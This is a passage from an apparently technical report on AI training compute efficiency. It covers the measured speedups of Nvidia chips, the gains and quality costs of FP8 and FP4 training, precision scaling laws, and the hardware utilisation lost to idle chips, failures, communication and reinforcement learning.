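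Comparisons between chips reveal little about the effect of number formats, because the chips differ in other ways too. In Nvidia's own results that month, the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale, although its peak FP4 speed is only 1.5 times as high. Nvidia attributes the faster training to the GB300's larger memory and power budget. With more memory, each chip can hold a larger part of the model and spend less time waiting for data from other chips.

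Rubin appeared in the round of November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared its speed per chip with that of the GB300 on all seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of training | Rubin compared with GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Language model | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Language model | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B | Adapting a finished model | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 1.5× |
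| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 1.4× |

All seven results are below the 2.3-fold rise in peak FP4 speed and far below the 3.5-fold rise in FP8. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3, came closest, and 1,024 Rubin chips trained it in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03. Communication between chips did little to slow training at that scale, since *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports about 97 per cent efficiency when Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 chips. The gap between the measured and peak gains may narrow as Nvidia tunes its software, and newer versions have already shortened some of these times.

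The low result for reinforcement learning matters especially to frontier developers, who use it to teach models to reason and act. The model generates many answers, and training then reinforces the better ones. The speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can multiply. Shorter numbers still help, but mostly by reducing the data the chip has to read.

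Google (2026) entered Ironwood TPUs in the same round, alongside Nvidia chips in its cloud. Ironwood competed in formats longer than FP4.

### From speed to compute per dollar

Training faster on the same machines lowers the cost of everything a job uses, including the chips, the building and the network. If a job runs 1.4 times as fast, the developer gets 1.4 times as much compute per dollar. If Nvidia receives 44 per cent of data-centre spending, its gross margin would have to fall from 75 to about 29 per cent to deliver the same gain.

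Nvidia also estimated that, at public rental prices, GB200 systems training Llama 3.1 405B in FP4 delivered almost twice the performance per dollar of H100s in FP8. The GB200s were up to 3.2 times as fast, so an hour on one must have cost about 1.6 times as much. Without the 1.4-fold gain from FP4 and better software, the advantage per dollar would have been about 1.4-fold, so the new hardware contributed roughly half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale. Large developers negotiate their own prices, but the same percentage discount on both chips would not change the comparison.

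The FP4 result also gives a rough estimate of the speedup from BF16 to FP8. The multiplications that FP4 can speed up would take twice as long in BF16 as in FP8. If they take up 57 per cent of an FP8 training step, the same step would take 1.57 times as long in BF16. FP8 training would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as BF16 training, and FP4 training 2.2 times as fast. These figures assume that FP8 and FP4 speed up the same layers and that the whole 1.4-times speedup comes from FP4, so the real gains could be smaller.

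| Current format | New format | Estimated gain on a GB200 | Years of progress at 1.4× to 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP8 | 1.6× | 1.3–1.7 |
| BF16 | FP4 | 2.2× | 2.3–3.0 |
| FP8 | FP4 | up to 1.4× | 1.0–1.3 |

On the GB300, where FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, the last gain would be 1.6 instead of 1.4. On Rubin, FP4 is again twice as fast as FP8.

### Who already trains in fewer bits

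DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in December 2024, is the early public example of FP8 training. DeepSeek did most of the model's matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept attention, normalisation and the first and last layers in 16 or 32 bits. Meta said in April 2025 that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model at the time, in FP8 on 32,000 chips.

The clearest example of a full-scale FP4 training run is Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters that Nvidia trained using NVFP4 and released in 2026. It is far smaller than a frontier model, but it shows that the format has been used for more than benchmark runs lasting a few minutes.

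OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the number formats of their largest runs. Nvidia's chips have supported FP8 since the H100, and DeepSeek published its method for training in FP8 two years ago, so the leading developers probably no longer do most of their training in BF16. It is safer to assume that they already have the gain from FP8 and have at most a factor of 1.4 left on chips like the GB200, or less if they have moved to FP4 without announcing it.

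The remaining gain also depends on whose chips a developer uses. In 8 bits, renting Ironwood gives about 1.29 times as much peak compute per dollar as renting a GB200, while FP4 makes the GB200 up to 1.4 times as productive. A developer can't combine the two gains, because Ironwood lacks FP4 hardware. If FP4 delivers the full 1.4, a rented GB200 running in 4 bits is slightly cheaper for the same work than a rented Ironwood running in 8, unless Ironwood gets closer to its rated speed than the GB200 does. The TPU 8t supports FP4, so Google and Anthropic could gain from it as they replace their older TPUs.

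Nvidia's customers already have the chips they need for FP4. If they adopt it in the next two years, they will have used up the gain before a plateau that begins after 2028.

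## How low can precision go before model quality suffers?

Models trained in FP4 have so far learned slightly less from each token, which offsets part of the cost savings. In the largest experiments, 4-bit training produced a loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) about 0.3 to 1.5 per cent higher than 8- or 16-bit training would have. Closing that gap takes extra computation, which reduces the gain from at most 1.4 times to between 1.1 and 1.3 times. Going below four bits would add little speed.

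### Why training breaks down in few bits

At each training step, the software computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then adjusts the parameters. A parameter reaches its final value through hundreds of thousands of these adjustments, most of them tiny.

FP4 uses four bits per number, which allows 16 codes. These represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, so zero appears twice and only 15 values are distinct. To store a block of numbers, a chip divides them by the block's scale factor and rounds each result to the nearest FP4 value. The table shows what eight numbers become after they are rounded this way and multiplied back to their original scale. Real blocks have 16 or 32 numbers.

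| Original | NVFP4, scale 0.07 | MXFP4, scale 0.125 | Last number changed to 4.2, scale 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| −0.11 | −0.105 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.28 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −0.035 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.375 | 4.2 |
| Average error | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.071 |

A scale of 0.07 suits this block because it turns the largest number, 0.42, into 6. Dividing 0.17 by 0.07 gives 2.43, and the nearest FP4 value is 2, so 0.17 becomes 0.14, an error of 18 per cent. In the last column, one outlier makes the scale ten times larger, so five of the other seven numbers round to zero.

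Rounding to zero is especially harmful to gradients. A gradient that is always smaller than a quarter of the scale factor is rounded to zero every time, so its parameter never moves, even if a thousand small adjustments would have added up to a large one. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports, for example, that 7 per cent of the parameters in its 120-billion-parameter model had gradients of exactly zero by the end of training. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and switching back to BF16 brought the number down to normal.

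Larger gradients don't disappear, but rounding to the nearest value can push them repeatedly in the same direction, and these errors build up over a long run. Even errors that cancel out on average slow learning once they are large compared with the gradient. Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, derived a threshold under simplifying assumptions. If σ is the standard deviation of the rounding error, training makes little further progress once

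average gradient per parameter < √3 × σ

In a test on a model with 60 million parameters, switching to more precise gradients partway through training immediately closed the gap with the full-precision run.

### Remedies and what they cost

Giving each small block its own scale confines the damage from an outlier to that block. NVFP4 limits the damage further than MXFP4 because its blocks hold 16 numbers instead of 32. Its scales also fit more closely because they are stored as 8-bit floating-point numbers, while MXFP4 allows only powers of two. In the example, MXFP4 must round the scale from 0.07 up to 0.125, which leaves the two largest FP4 values unused and raises the average error by 60 per cent. NVFP4 also adds a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which takes extra time because the chip must read the matrix once to find the scale and again to apply it. Even smaller blocks would help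 little, since Chmiel and colleagues found diminishing returns below 16 numbers.

Stochastic rounding prevents errors from building up in one direction. A value of 0.1 would normally round to 0, but here it rounds to 0.5 one time in five, so its average over many steps is still 0.1. Blackwell chips have hardware for this, so its main drawback is lower accuracy rather than extra time. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) found that stochastic rounding had about 2.5 times the mean squared error of rounding to the nearest value. Developers therefore usually reserve it for gradients. The paper's alternative, MS-EDEN, applies the randomness to the block scales instead of to each number, and its error is about 4 per cent above that of nearest rounding.

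Outliers can also be spread out before rounding, with a Hadamard transform. This multiplies a group of numbers by a matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1, apart from a common factor that preserves the group's overall size. For example, it turns the numbers 4.2, 0.25, −0.31 and 0.17 into 2.16, 1.74, 2.30 and 2.22, which are similar enough to share a scale without any of them becoming zero. The other matrix in the multiplication gets the matching transform, so the two cancel:

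(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

A transform on groups of 16 adds 16 multiplications per number, compared with several thousand in the matrix multiplication. Moving the numbers in and out of memory takes longer than these extra multiplications, so programmers combine the transform with other operations. According to *Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025), the paper's 4-bit method would run more slowly than ordinary 16-bit training without such work.

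The costliest remedy is to leave some layers out of FP4. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) recommends keeping about 15 per cent of the network, mostly the final layers, in BF16 or MXFP8. On a GB200, BF16 multiplication takes four times as long as FP4. If those layers account for 15 per cent of the multiplication and stay in BF16, then

multiplication time, compared with BF16 throughout = 0.85 ÷ 4 + 0.15 = 0.36

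FP8 would take 0.5, so FP4's advantage over FP8 falls from 2 times to 1.4 times, before counting the parts of training that don't speed up at all. Keeping the layers in MXFP8 instead would keep the advantage at 1.7 times.

Developers can't yet avoid keeping part of the network in higher precision than FP4. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best available techniques into one method and trained an 8-billion-parameter model entirely in FP4. After about 300 billion tokens, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. With the last 15 per cent of the network in BF16, training with the same method stayed stable for a trillion tokens.

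*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also found that keeping the final layers in higher precision helped most. With every technique in place, the loss was 0.59 per cent higher than with BF16. The gap grew to 0.66 per cent without stochastic rounding, 0.73 per cent without Hadamard transforms and 0.91 per cent without the higher-precision final layers.

Results differ on some of the other techniques. In Nvidia's experiments, stochastic rounding was essential, and flipping signs at random in the Hadamard transform helped large models. But Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* that either technique stopped a fully 4-bit run on AMD chips from converging, while a fixed Hadamard transform made it stable. They used a different format and a much shorter run, and warn that a method that works in one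 setting may fail in another.

### What the largest experiments found

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications per step. One computes the layer's output, another passes the gradient back to the previous layer, and the last computes the gradient of the layer's own weights. Early FP4 methods sped up only some of them. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025), for example, trained models on 100 billion tokens but kept their gradients in higher precision. The experiments in the table used FP4 for all three multiplications in most layers. The three largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

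| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Loss above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmiel and colleagues, 2025 | 7 billion | 200 billion | BF16 | Slight, then closed by a final phase in higher precision |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 2026 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
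| Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion active) | 25 trillion | No full baseline | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | Short BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% on average |

In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test, the gap with FP8 widened near the end of training, when the adjustments become smaller and smaller. Most benchmark scores barely differed from FP8's, such as 62.58 per cent against 62.62 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The average coding score was lower, at 56.7 against 59.5, but Nvidia suspects the difference is noise.

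Benchmarks are too noisy to detect such small differences. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of their models three times with the same FP4 method. The final loss varied by less than 0.1 per cent, but the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro scores varied by almost 10 per cent. Similar benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that FP4 does no harm, while a loss gap of 1 per cent is well outside the noise. Short experiments can also mislead. The ranking of methods settled only well after 150 billion tokens, and the weaker methods often looked better at first.

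The newest large FP4 run is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A second full run in BF16 would have been too expensive, so Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each in BF16 for another 74 billion. At the start of these continuations, FP4's loss was 0.27, 0.28 and 0.25 per cent higher than BF16's, so the penalty did not grow over most of the run. This method may understate the gap, because each continuation started from weights already trained in FP4.

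Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because Nvidia had switched from 32-bit to BF16 for adding up gradients in the output layer, and small contributions were lost when added to large ones. Nvidia returned to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit sums. It never explained the second divergence, near 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, so continued rounding in FP4 was probably not the cause, although earlier rounding may have contributed. Nvidia avoided the failure by starting the final phase of training early.

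Training Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. The largest training systems of 2024, with about 100,000 H100s, could perform roughly 50 times as much in three and a half months, so there is no public test of FP4 at frontier scale. Encouragingly, though, Ultra had a narrower gap than Nvidia's smaller models.

### Scaling laws for precision

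Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits by treating lower precision as a loss of parameters. For a model with N parameters whose weights have P bits each,

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. If γ were 2, for instance, a model would keep almost all of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 98 per cent at 8, 86 per cent at 4 and 63 per cent at 2. The first halving costs almost nothing, and each later one costs more. A developer could make up for the loss with a larger model, and Kumar and colleagues suggested that training larger models in lower precision might be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

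Later researchers kept the idea of effective parameters but found that they depend on more than the number of bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports large deviations from the 2024 law at low precision. Its revised law also depends on block size and on how a format divides its bits between exponent and mantissa. The revised law predicts that beyond some point, extra training data makes a low-precision model worse. Nemotron 3 Ultra's steady gap suggests that for a model of its size, any such limit for NVFP4 lies beyond 16 trillion tokens.

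Castro and colleagues separated the damage into two parts. Rounding in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions, acts like a loss of parameters, while rounding in the backward pass, where the software computes gradients, acts like a loss of data:

loss = [A ÷ (N × eff_N)^α + B ÷ (D × eff_D)^β]^γ + E

Here D is the number of training tokens, and eff_N and eff_D are the shares of parameters and data that remain effective. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments, and γ means something different here than in Kumar's formula. For Castro's MXFP4 method, eff_N was 0.64 and eff_D was 0.94. An older 4-bit method had values of 0.50 and 0.15, so better methods can recover much of the lost effectiveness that the earlier law would have attributed to the format. However, these values come from models with only 30 million parameters.

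### The net gain from FP4

A faster format may need more training to produce an equally good model, so the useful measure is

net gain = speedup ÷ extra training needed to reach the same loss

When Cim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on AMD's MI355X using MXFP4 with a fixed Hadamard transform, training steps ran 20 per cent faster than in FP8, but the model needed 8 to 9 per cent more tokens. The net speedup is about 11 per cent (1.20 ÷ 1.085 ≈ 1.11), close to the 9 to 10 per cent they report for the whole run. Without the transform, the model needed 26 to 27 per cent more tokens, which would have made FP4 slower overall than FP8.

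The scaling law in Castro et al. leads to a similar estimate. To match FP8, a model trained at the lower precision would need 1 ÷ 0.64 times as many parameters and 1 ÷ 0.94 times as many tokens, or 1.66 times the compute. Their software trained a block of layers up to 1.8 times as fast as FP8, so the net gain is at most 1.8 ÷ 1.66, or 1.08 times.

Closing a large loss gap takes a lot of extra data. In Nvidia's 2025 study, an 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss about 2.5 per cent above BF16's when trained in MXFP4 and 1.5 per cent above it in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing the remaining 1.5-point gap took as many extra tokens per point, NVFP4 would need over 50 per cent more tokens to match BF16, which would more than cancel a 1.4-fold speedup.

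Finishing the run in higher precision is cheaper. For its 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia closed the gap with FP8 by switching to BF16 for the last 18 per cent of training. On a GB200, training in FP4 is at most 1.4 times as fast as in FP8, and training in BF16 takes about 1.6 times as long, so

training time compared with FP8 = 0.82 ÷ 1.4 + 0.18 × 1.6 = 0.87

The net gain is 1.14. Nvidia suggests that MXFP8 might also work for the final part of the run, which would raise the gain to 1.31. The 1.4 figure comes from MLPerf's short runs, so it doesn't reflect the gap that appears late in long runs.

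A developer can also accept the gap in loss. Nvidia tried moving Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but benchmark scores did not, so Nvidia trained the final model with its FP4 method throughout. A frontier developer might decide differently, since it pays for larger runs to get small reductions in loss. If it insists on the same loss, a net gain of 1.1x to 1.3x is worth 0.3 to 1.0 years of ordinary progress.

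### Below four bits

Researchers have trained models with even fewer bits. In ternary models, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with 1-bit weights and activations. But in its comparison of models of equal cost, 4 bits did slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher precision.

Most of this work aims to make finished models cheaper to run. QuEST rounds only the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of training computation, and leaves the gradients in higher precision. Training in few bits from the start may not be the best way to produce low-bit models. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes ParetoQ, a comparison of 1-bit to 4-bit models with up to 8 billion parameters. Spending about 90 per cent of the training budget in full precision and then switching to low-bit training worked better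 than using few bits throughout, and models with 2 bits or fewer needed more tokens. The ternary experiments are also small, ranging from 132 million parameters in *TernaryLM* (2026) to 3.9 billion in the Spectra project.

Current chips offer no extra speed for formats below 4 bits. Nvidia's list of Blackwell's low-precision formats stops at 4 bits, and the peak speeds published for Rubin and Google's TPU 8t go no lower than FP4. Formats between 4 and 8 bits don't necessarily help either, since Blackwell multiplies 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones.

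Even with suitable hardware, precision can be halved only four times from 16 bits, to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and chips already support the first two steps. Each halving also speeds up training less than the one before, because multiplication takes up a shrinking share of the time. On a GB200, the first makes training about 1.6 times as fast, and the second adds a factor of up to 1.4. If a future chip doubled multiplication speed again at 2 bits, training would run only 1.25 times as fast as at 4 bits, and a final halving to 1 bit would add a factor of 1.14.

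Better methods could still make 2-bit training accurate, as they made 4-bit training practical between early 2025 and 2026. But a 1.25-fold speedup is worth less than a year of ordinary progress, and needing 25 per cent more tokens to reach the same quality would cancel it.

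## How much computing power is lost to low utilisation?

Shorter number formats raise a chip's rated speed, but developers get only part of that speed. A training job on Nvidia hardware typically uses about 30 per cent of it, and idle chips and restarts lower the average further. Raising utilisation from 30 to 45 per cent would give a developer 1.5 times as much compute from the same machines, a gain equal to 1.2 to 1.5 years of ordinary progress. Engineers achieved a gain of about that size on the H100 in a single year. But faster chips and larger clusters tend to lower utilisation, so part of any future gain will only offset that loss.

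### Three losses that multiply

A developer loses computing power in three ways. Some of its chips have no useful job, because they are under repair, in reserve or waiting for the next experiment. Others belong to a job that has crashed and is restarting or repeating lost work. The share of a job's time that produces lasting progress is its goodput. Even in a job that runs normally, the chips spend much of their time on things other than the model's arithmetic. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measures how much of the rated speed remains:

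MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP the model needs per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

The formula usually counts six FLOP per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradients. It leaves out calculations that a chip repeats to save memory, so a busy chip can have a low MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that the more familiar "GPU utilisation" figure can mislead because it may stay high while a chip mostly waits for data from memory.

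The three shares multiply:

share of peak put to use = share of chips in use × goodput × MFU

A developer with 80 per cent of its chips in use, 90 per cent goodput and 35 per cent MFU gets 25 per cent of the peak speed it paid for. Perfect scheduling and reliability would raise that only to 35 per cent, so most of the loss comes from low MFU.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives all three shares for one large job. Reflection AI, a developer of open models, trained Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300 chips. It assigned 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to the job, goodput was 77 per cent, and MFU averaged 18 per cent in BF16. Multiplying the three shares gives 12 per cent of peak. This slightly overstates the waste, because the spare machines ran less urgent work and Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

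Without the spares, the product is 14 per cent, and a separate estimate gives a similar figure. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At peak speed, the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days, so they delivered 13 per cent of their peak.

### Idle chips and restarts

Long training runs are the easiest way to keep chips busy, but final training runs account for less than half of R&D compute spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases this finding on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments. Researchers start many at once, then leave chips idle while they study the results, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*.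 A developer can fill some of this idle time with work that can stop at short notice, as Reflection did on its spare machines.

Failures become a bigger problem as training jobs grow, because the chips work in step and one fault usually stops them all. Meta's 16,384-chip cluster for Llama 3.1 failed about every three hours, and recovery could take tens of minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). If each recovery takes 20 minutes, the job loses 11 per cent of its time. A cluster of 100,000 equally reliable chips would fail about every half-hour, and 20-minute recoveries would take up two thirds of its time. Developers therefore have to recover faster or make their hardware more reliable to keep goodput from falling as clusters grow.

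Beam's training recovered from 103 interruptions. The median job was running again after 9.7 minutes, but it then took 34 minutes to reach 90 per cent of its normal speed, so a typical restart lost roughly an hour. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back to normal. Reflection restarted training for the last fifth of the steps with fixes that included better detection of hardware faults and a different schedule for saving progress. Goodput rose from 73 to 92 per cent, a 1.26-fold gain, although the 92 per cent figure covers only 3.4 days.

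Sometimes a few bad machines cause many of the problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that three of the 63 machines in a 504-chip Blackwell cluster accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators had to exclude a machine from a job. Better hardware screening can't prevent every interruption, because jobs are also stopped for other reasons, such as a sudden rise in the model's loss (*BootSeer*, 2025). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that new code for training on long texts caused several failures during one run.

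### Why a running job falls short of peak

Power limits reduce a chip's speed even when it is only multiplying large matrices. In the maximum-throughput tests that Patel and colleagues describe, Blackwell chips reached 70-odd per cent of peak, Nvidia's older Hopper chips about 80 per cent and AMD's MI300 series 50 to 70 per cent. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct measurement of the effect by Nvidia engineers. During a sustained BF16 multiplication, an H100 averaged 1,352 megahertz rather than the 1,830 assumed in its rated speed, so the lower clock speed alone limited it to 74 per cent of peak.

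Real training also needs constant communication, because chips must combine their gradients and exchange parts of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this overhead at roughly 10 to 15 per cent with 64 chips. According to the same source, scattering a 512-chip job across a cluster at random can congest the network and make the job two to three times slower.

Developers try to hide the time spent moving data between chips by calculating at the same time, but the two tasks compete for the same parts of the chip. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues tested this at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026). Data transfers took up 15 per cent of the time, so hiding them completely would have raised throughput by up to 17 per cent. Throughput rose by only 1 per cent, because running both at once made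 the matrix multiplications take 20 per cent longer and the data transfers nearly twice as long.

Large jobs lose more time in the pipelines that divide a model's layers among groups of chips, even when every group has the same amount of work. At the start of a training step the later groups wait for work to reach them, and at the end the earlier groups run out of it. With p groups, and a batch of text split into m equal pieces,

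idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four groups of chips and 12 pieces of work, the chips are idle 20 per cent of the time. Smaller pieces would shorten the gaps, but they would also make each multiplication smaller and less efficient.

If a chip ran at 74 per cent of its rated clock frequency, then lost 12 per cent of its throughput to communication and 20 per cent of the remainder to pipeline gaps, it would reach 52 per cent of its peak. Memory limits reduce this further. Steps such as normalisation do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the chip spends most of its time during them waiting for data. When memory runs short, chips may also discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. In a test by Tao and colleagues, recalculating results for every layer cut peak memory use by a quarter but lowered throughput by 21 per cent.

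These problems lower utilisation more in mixture-of-experts models. Such models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, so they need little arithmetic for their size. But the chips must still store and update every expert, and move tokens to whichever chips hold the right ones. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, and the chips with less work wait for the rest. Tao and colleagues compared the routing a model learns with random routing, which spreads tokens almost evenly. With experts spread over eight chips, learned routing was about 9 per cent slower.

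### Published figures

Google, which introduced MFU, reported 46 per cent in 2022 for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. ByteDance reached 55 per cent in 2024 with MegaScale, its system for training on more than 10,000 chips. Meta reported 41 per cent for Llama 3 405B. All three figures are for dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives results for Llama 3 405B on Nvidia's own cluster, in BF16 and FP8.

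The last column of the table multiplies MFU by peak speed to give each chip's useful speed, in trillions of operations per second.

| Training job | Chips | Peak used for MFU | MFU | Useful speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% | 130 |
| MegaScale, 175B model, 2024 | 12,288 Nvidia Ampere | BF16 | 55% | 170 |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,000 H100 | BF16 | 41% | 410 |
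| Llama 3 405B benchmark, 2025 | 2,304 H100 | BF16 | 54% | 530 |
| Llama 3 405B benchmark, 2025 | 2,304 H100 | FP8 | 43% | 850 |
| 608 Nvidia research jobs, 2025 | 8–5,888 H100 | BF16 | 25% | 250 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% | 470 |
| Allen Institute, 296B model, 2026 | 512 B300 | BF16 | 34% | 770 |
| Allen Institute, 1.2T model, 2026 | 512 B300 | BF16, but trained in MXFP8 | 38% | 860 |

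Beam's 21 per cent is its steady rate, which excludes the slow periods after restarts. The GB300's BF16 peak is 2.3 times the H100's, yet Beam got only about a sixth more useful work from each chip than Meta did with Llama 3. The chip is only part of the reason, since Beam is a mixture of experts and Llama 3 is not. The Allen Institute's models are also mixtures of experts, and they reached 31 to 40 per cent of the BF16 peak on the same generation of hardware. Those are the best readings from runs with random routing on no more than 512 chips, so they show what good software can do under favourable conditions.

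Everyday jobs tend to have lower utilisation than showcase runs. Pedersen and colleagues, the source of the 608 research jobs, also reviewed a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters. MFU there averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 per cent they consider healthy, although they had MFU data for only a fifth of the workloads. Switching off a debugging option in one 256-chip robotics job raised its utilisation 2.5-fold. Patel and colleagues use 30 per cent as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips in general.

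Recent figures from frontier developers are scarce. The Information reported in 2026, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, that xAI's MFU had been around 11 per cent on about 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40 per cent. If the 11 per cent is an average over the whole fleet, including idle chips, it should be compared with the 25 per cent in the worked example rather than with the MFU of a single job.

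xAI aims for 50 per cent, according to Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*. The article also credits Meta with 43 per cent and Google with 46. Those numbers match the best published results for Llama 3 and PaLM, so they probably describe single training runs from years ago and not the companies' present fleets.

### Why MFU depends on the number format

In the Llama 3 benchmark, training was faster in FP8 than in BF16, even though MFU was 43 per cent rather than 54 per cent. The H100's peak speed in FP8 is twice its peak in BF16, so the lower MFU still meant 1.6 times as much work per second. MFU falls because a shorter format speeds up only part of each training step.

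Utilisation depends heavily on which peak it is measured against. In Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 entry in the MLPerf speed test, each GB300 performed 1,648 trillion useful operations per second, which is 66 per cent of the chip's BF16 peak, 33 per cent of its FP8 peak or 11 per cent of its FP4 peak. A low figure may therefore reflect the choice of a high peak. *The yield rate of large training clusters*, a blog post by the start-up Ceramic, puts typical model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) at 40 per cent, but only 20 per cent for mixtures of experts trained in FP8. The two figures are equal when measured against the BF16 peak, because the FP8 peak is twice as high.

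Some researchers avoid the problem by always dividing by the BF16 peak. Tao and colleagues did this for their MXFP8 run, which would score 19 per cent against the FP8 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the same convention for FP4, and says the result measures effective training speed, not how busy the 4-bit circuits are. Under this convention, a switch to a shorter format looks like better utilisation, so anyone who counts the gain from FP8 or FP4 separately needs to hold the format fixed when estimating the gain from MFU.

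Pedersen and colleagues instead calculated a blended peak for a 6,144-chip GB200 run that mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16. When the developers switched everything to BF16 to investigate problems, training continued at about the same speed, and MFU rose only because the peak was lower. The shorter formats were therefore adding almost no speed in that job, perhaps because something other than multiplication was limiting the chips. Better software could have gained more speed from FP4.

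Mistakes in counting the model's operations can distort MFU even more. One 288-chip job in Nvidia's fleet appeared to reach 54 per cent, among the best results there, because the software overstated the size of the inputs handled by the model's experts. The corrected figure was 18 per cent.

### Reinforcement learning

MFU is even lower in reinforcement learning, because generating answers uses little of a chip's capacity for arithmetic. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory but perform only about two operations with each parameter. One read can serve many answers generated at once, but SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* still describes this stage as usually limited by memory, with a naturally low MFU.

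Waiting for the longest answers lowers utilisation further. Suppose the answers in a batch take ten minutes on average and the longest takes 30. If training can't begin until all of them are finished, the answer slots on the generating chips are only a third full on average, and the training chips sit idle for half an hour.

Asynchronous systems avoid most of that wait. In Reflection's version, some chips generate answers continuously while others train on those already finished. The training chips send out each new version of the model when it is ready, and the generating chips switch to it even in the middle of an answer. A long answer may therefore come from several versions of the model, and some training data is stale by the time it is used. Reflection had to keep adjusting the number of answers in progress, because the training chips waited for data when there were too few and the data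 became stale when there were too many.

Even so, generation needed most of the chips. At its largest, the system had 8,576 chips for generating answers and 1,920 for training. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If Reflection trained once on every answer, each generating chip did about one thirteenth as much useful arithmetic as a training chip. Beam's MFU was 13.7 per cent in an earlier training stage, which used texts of up to 32,000 tokens. If the training chips matched that, the average MFU for the whole system was about 3 per cent.

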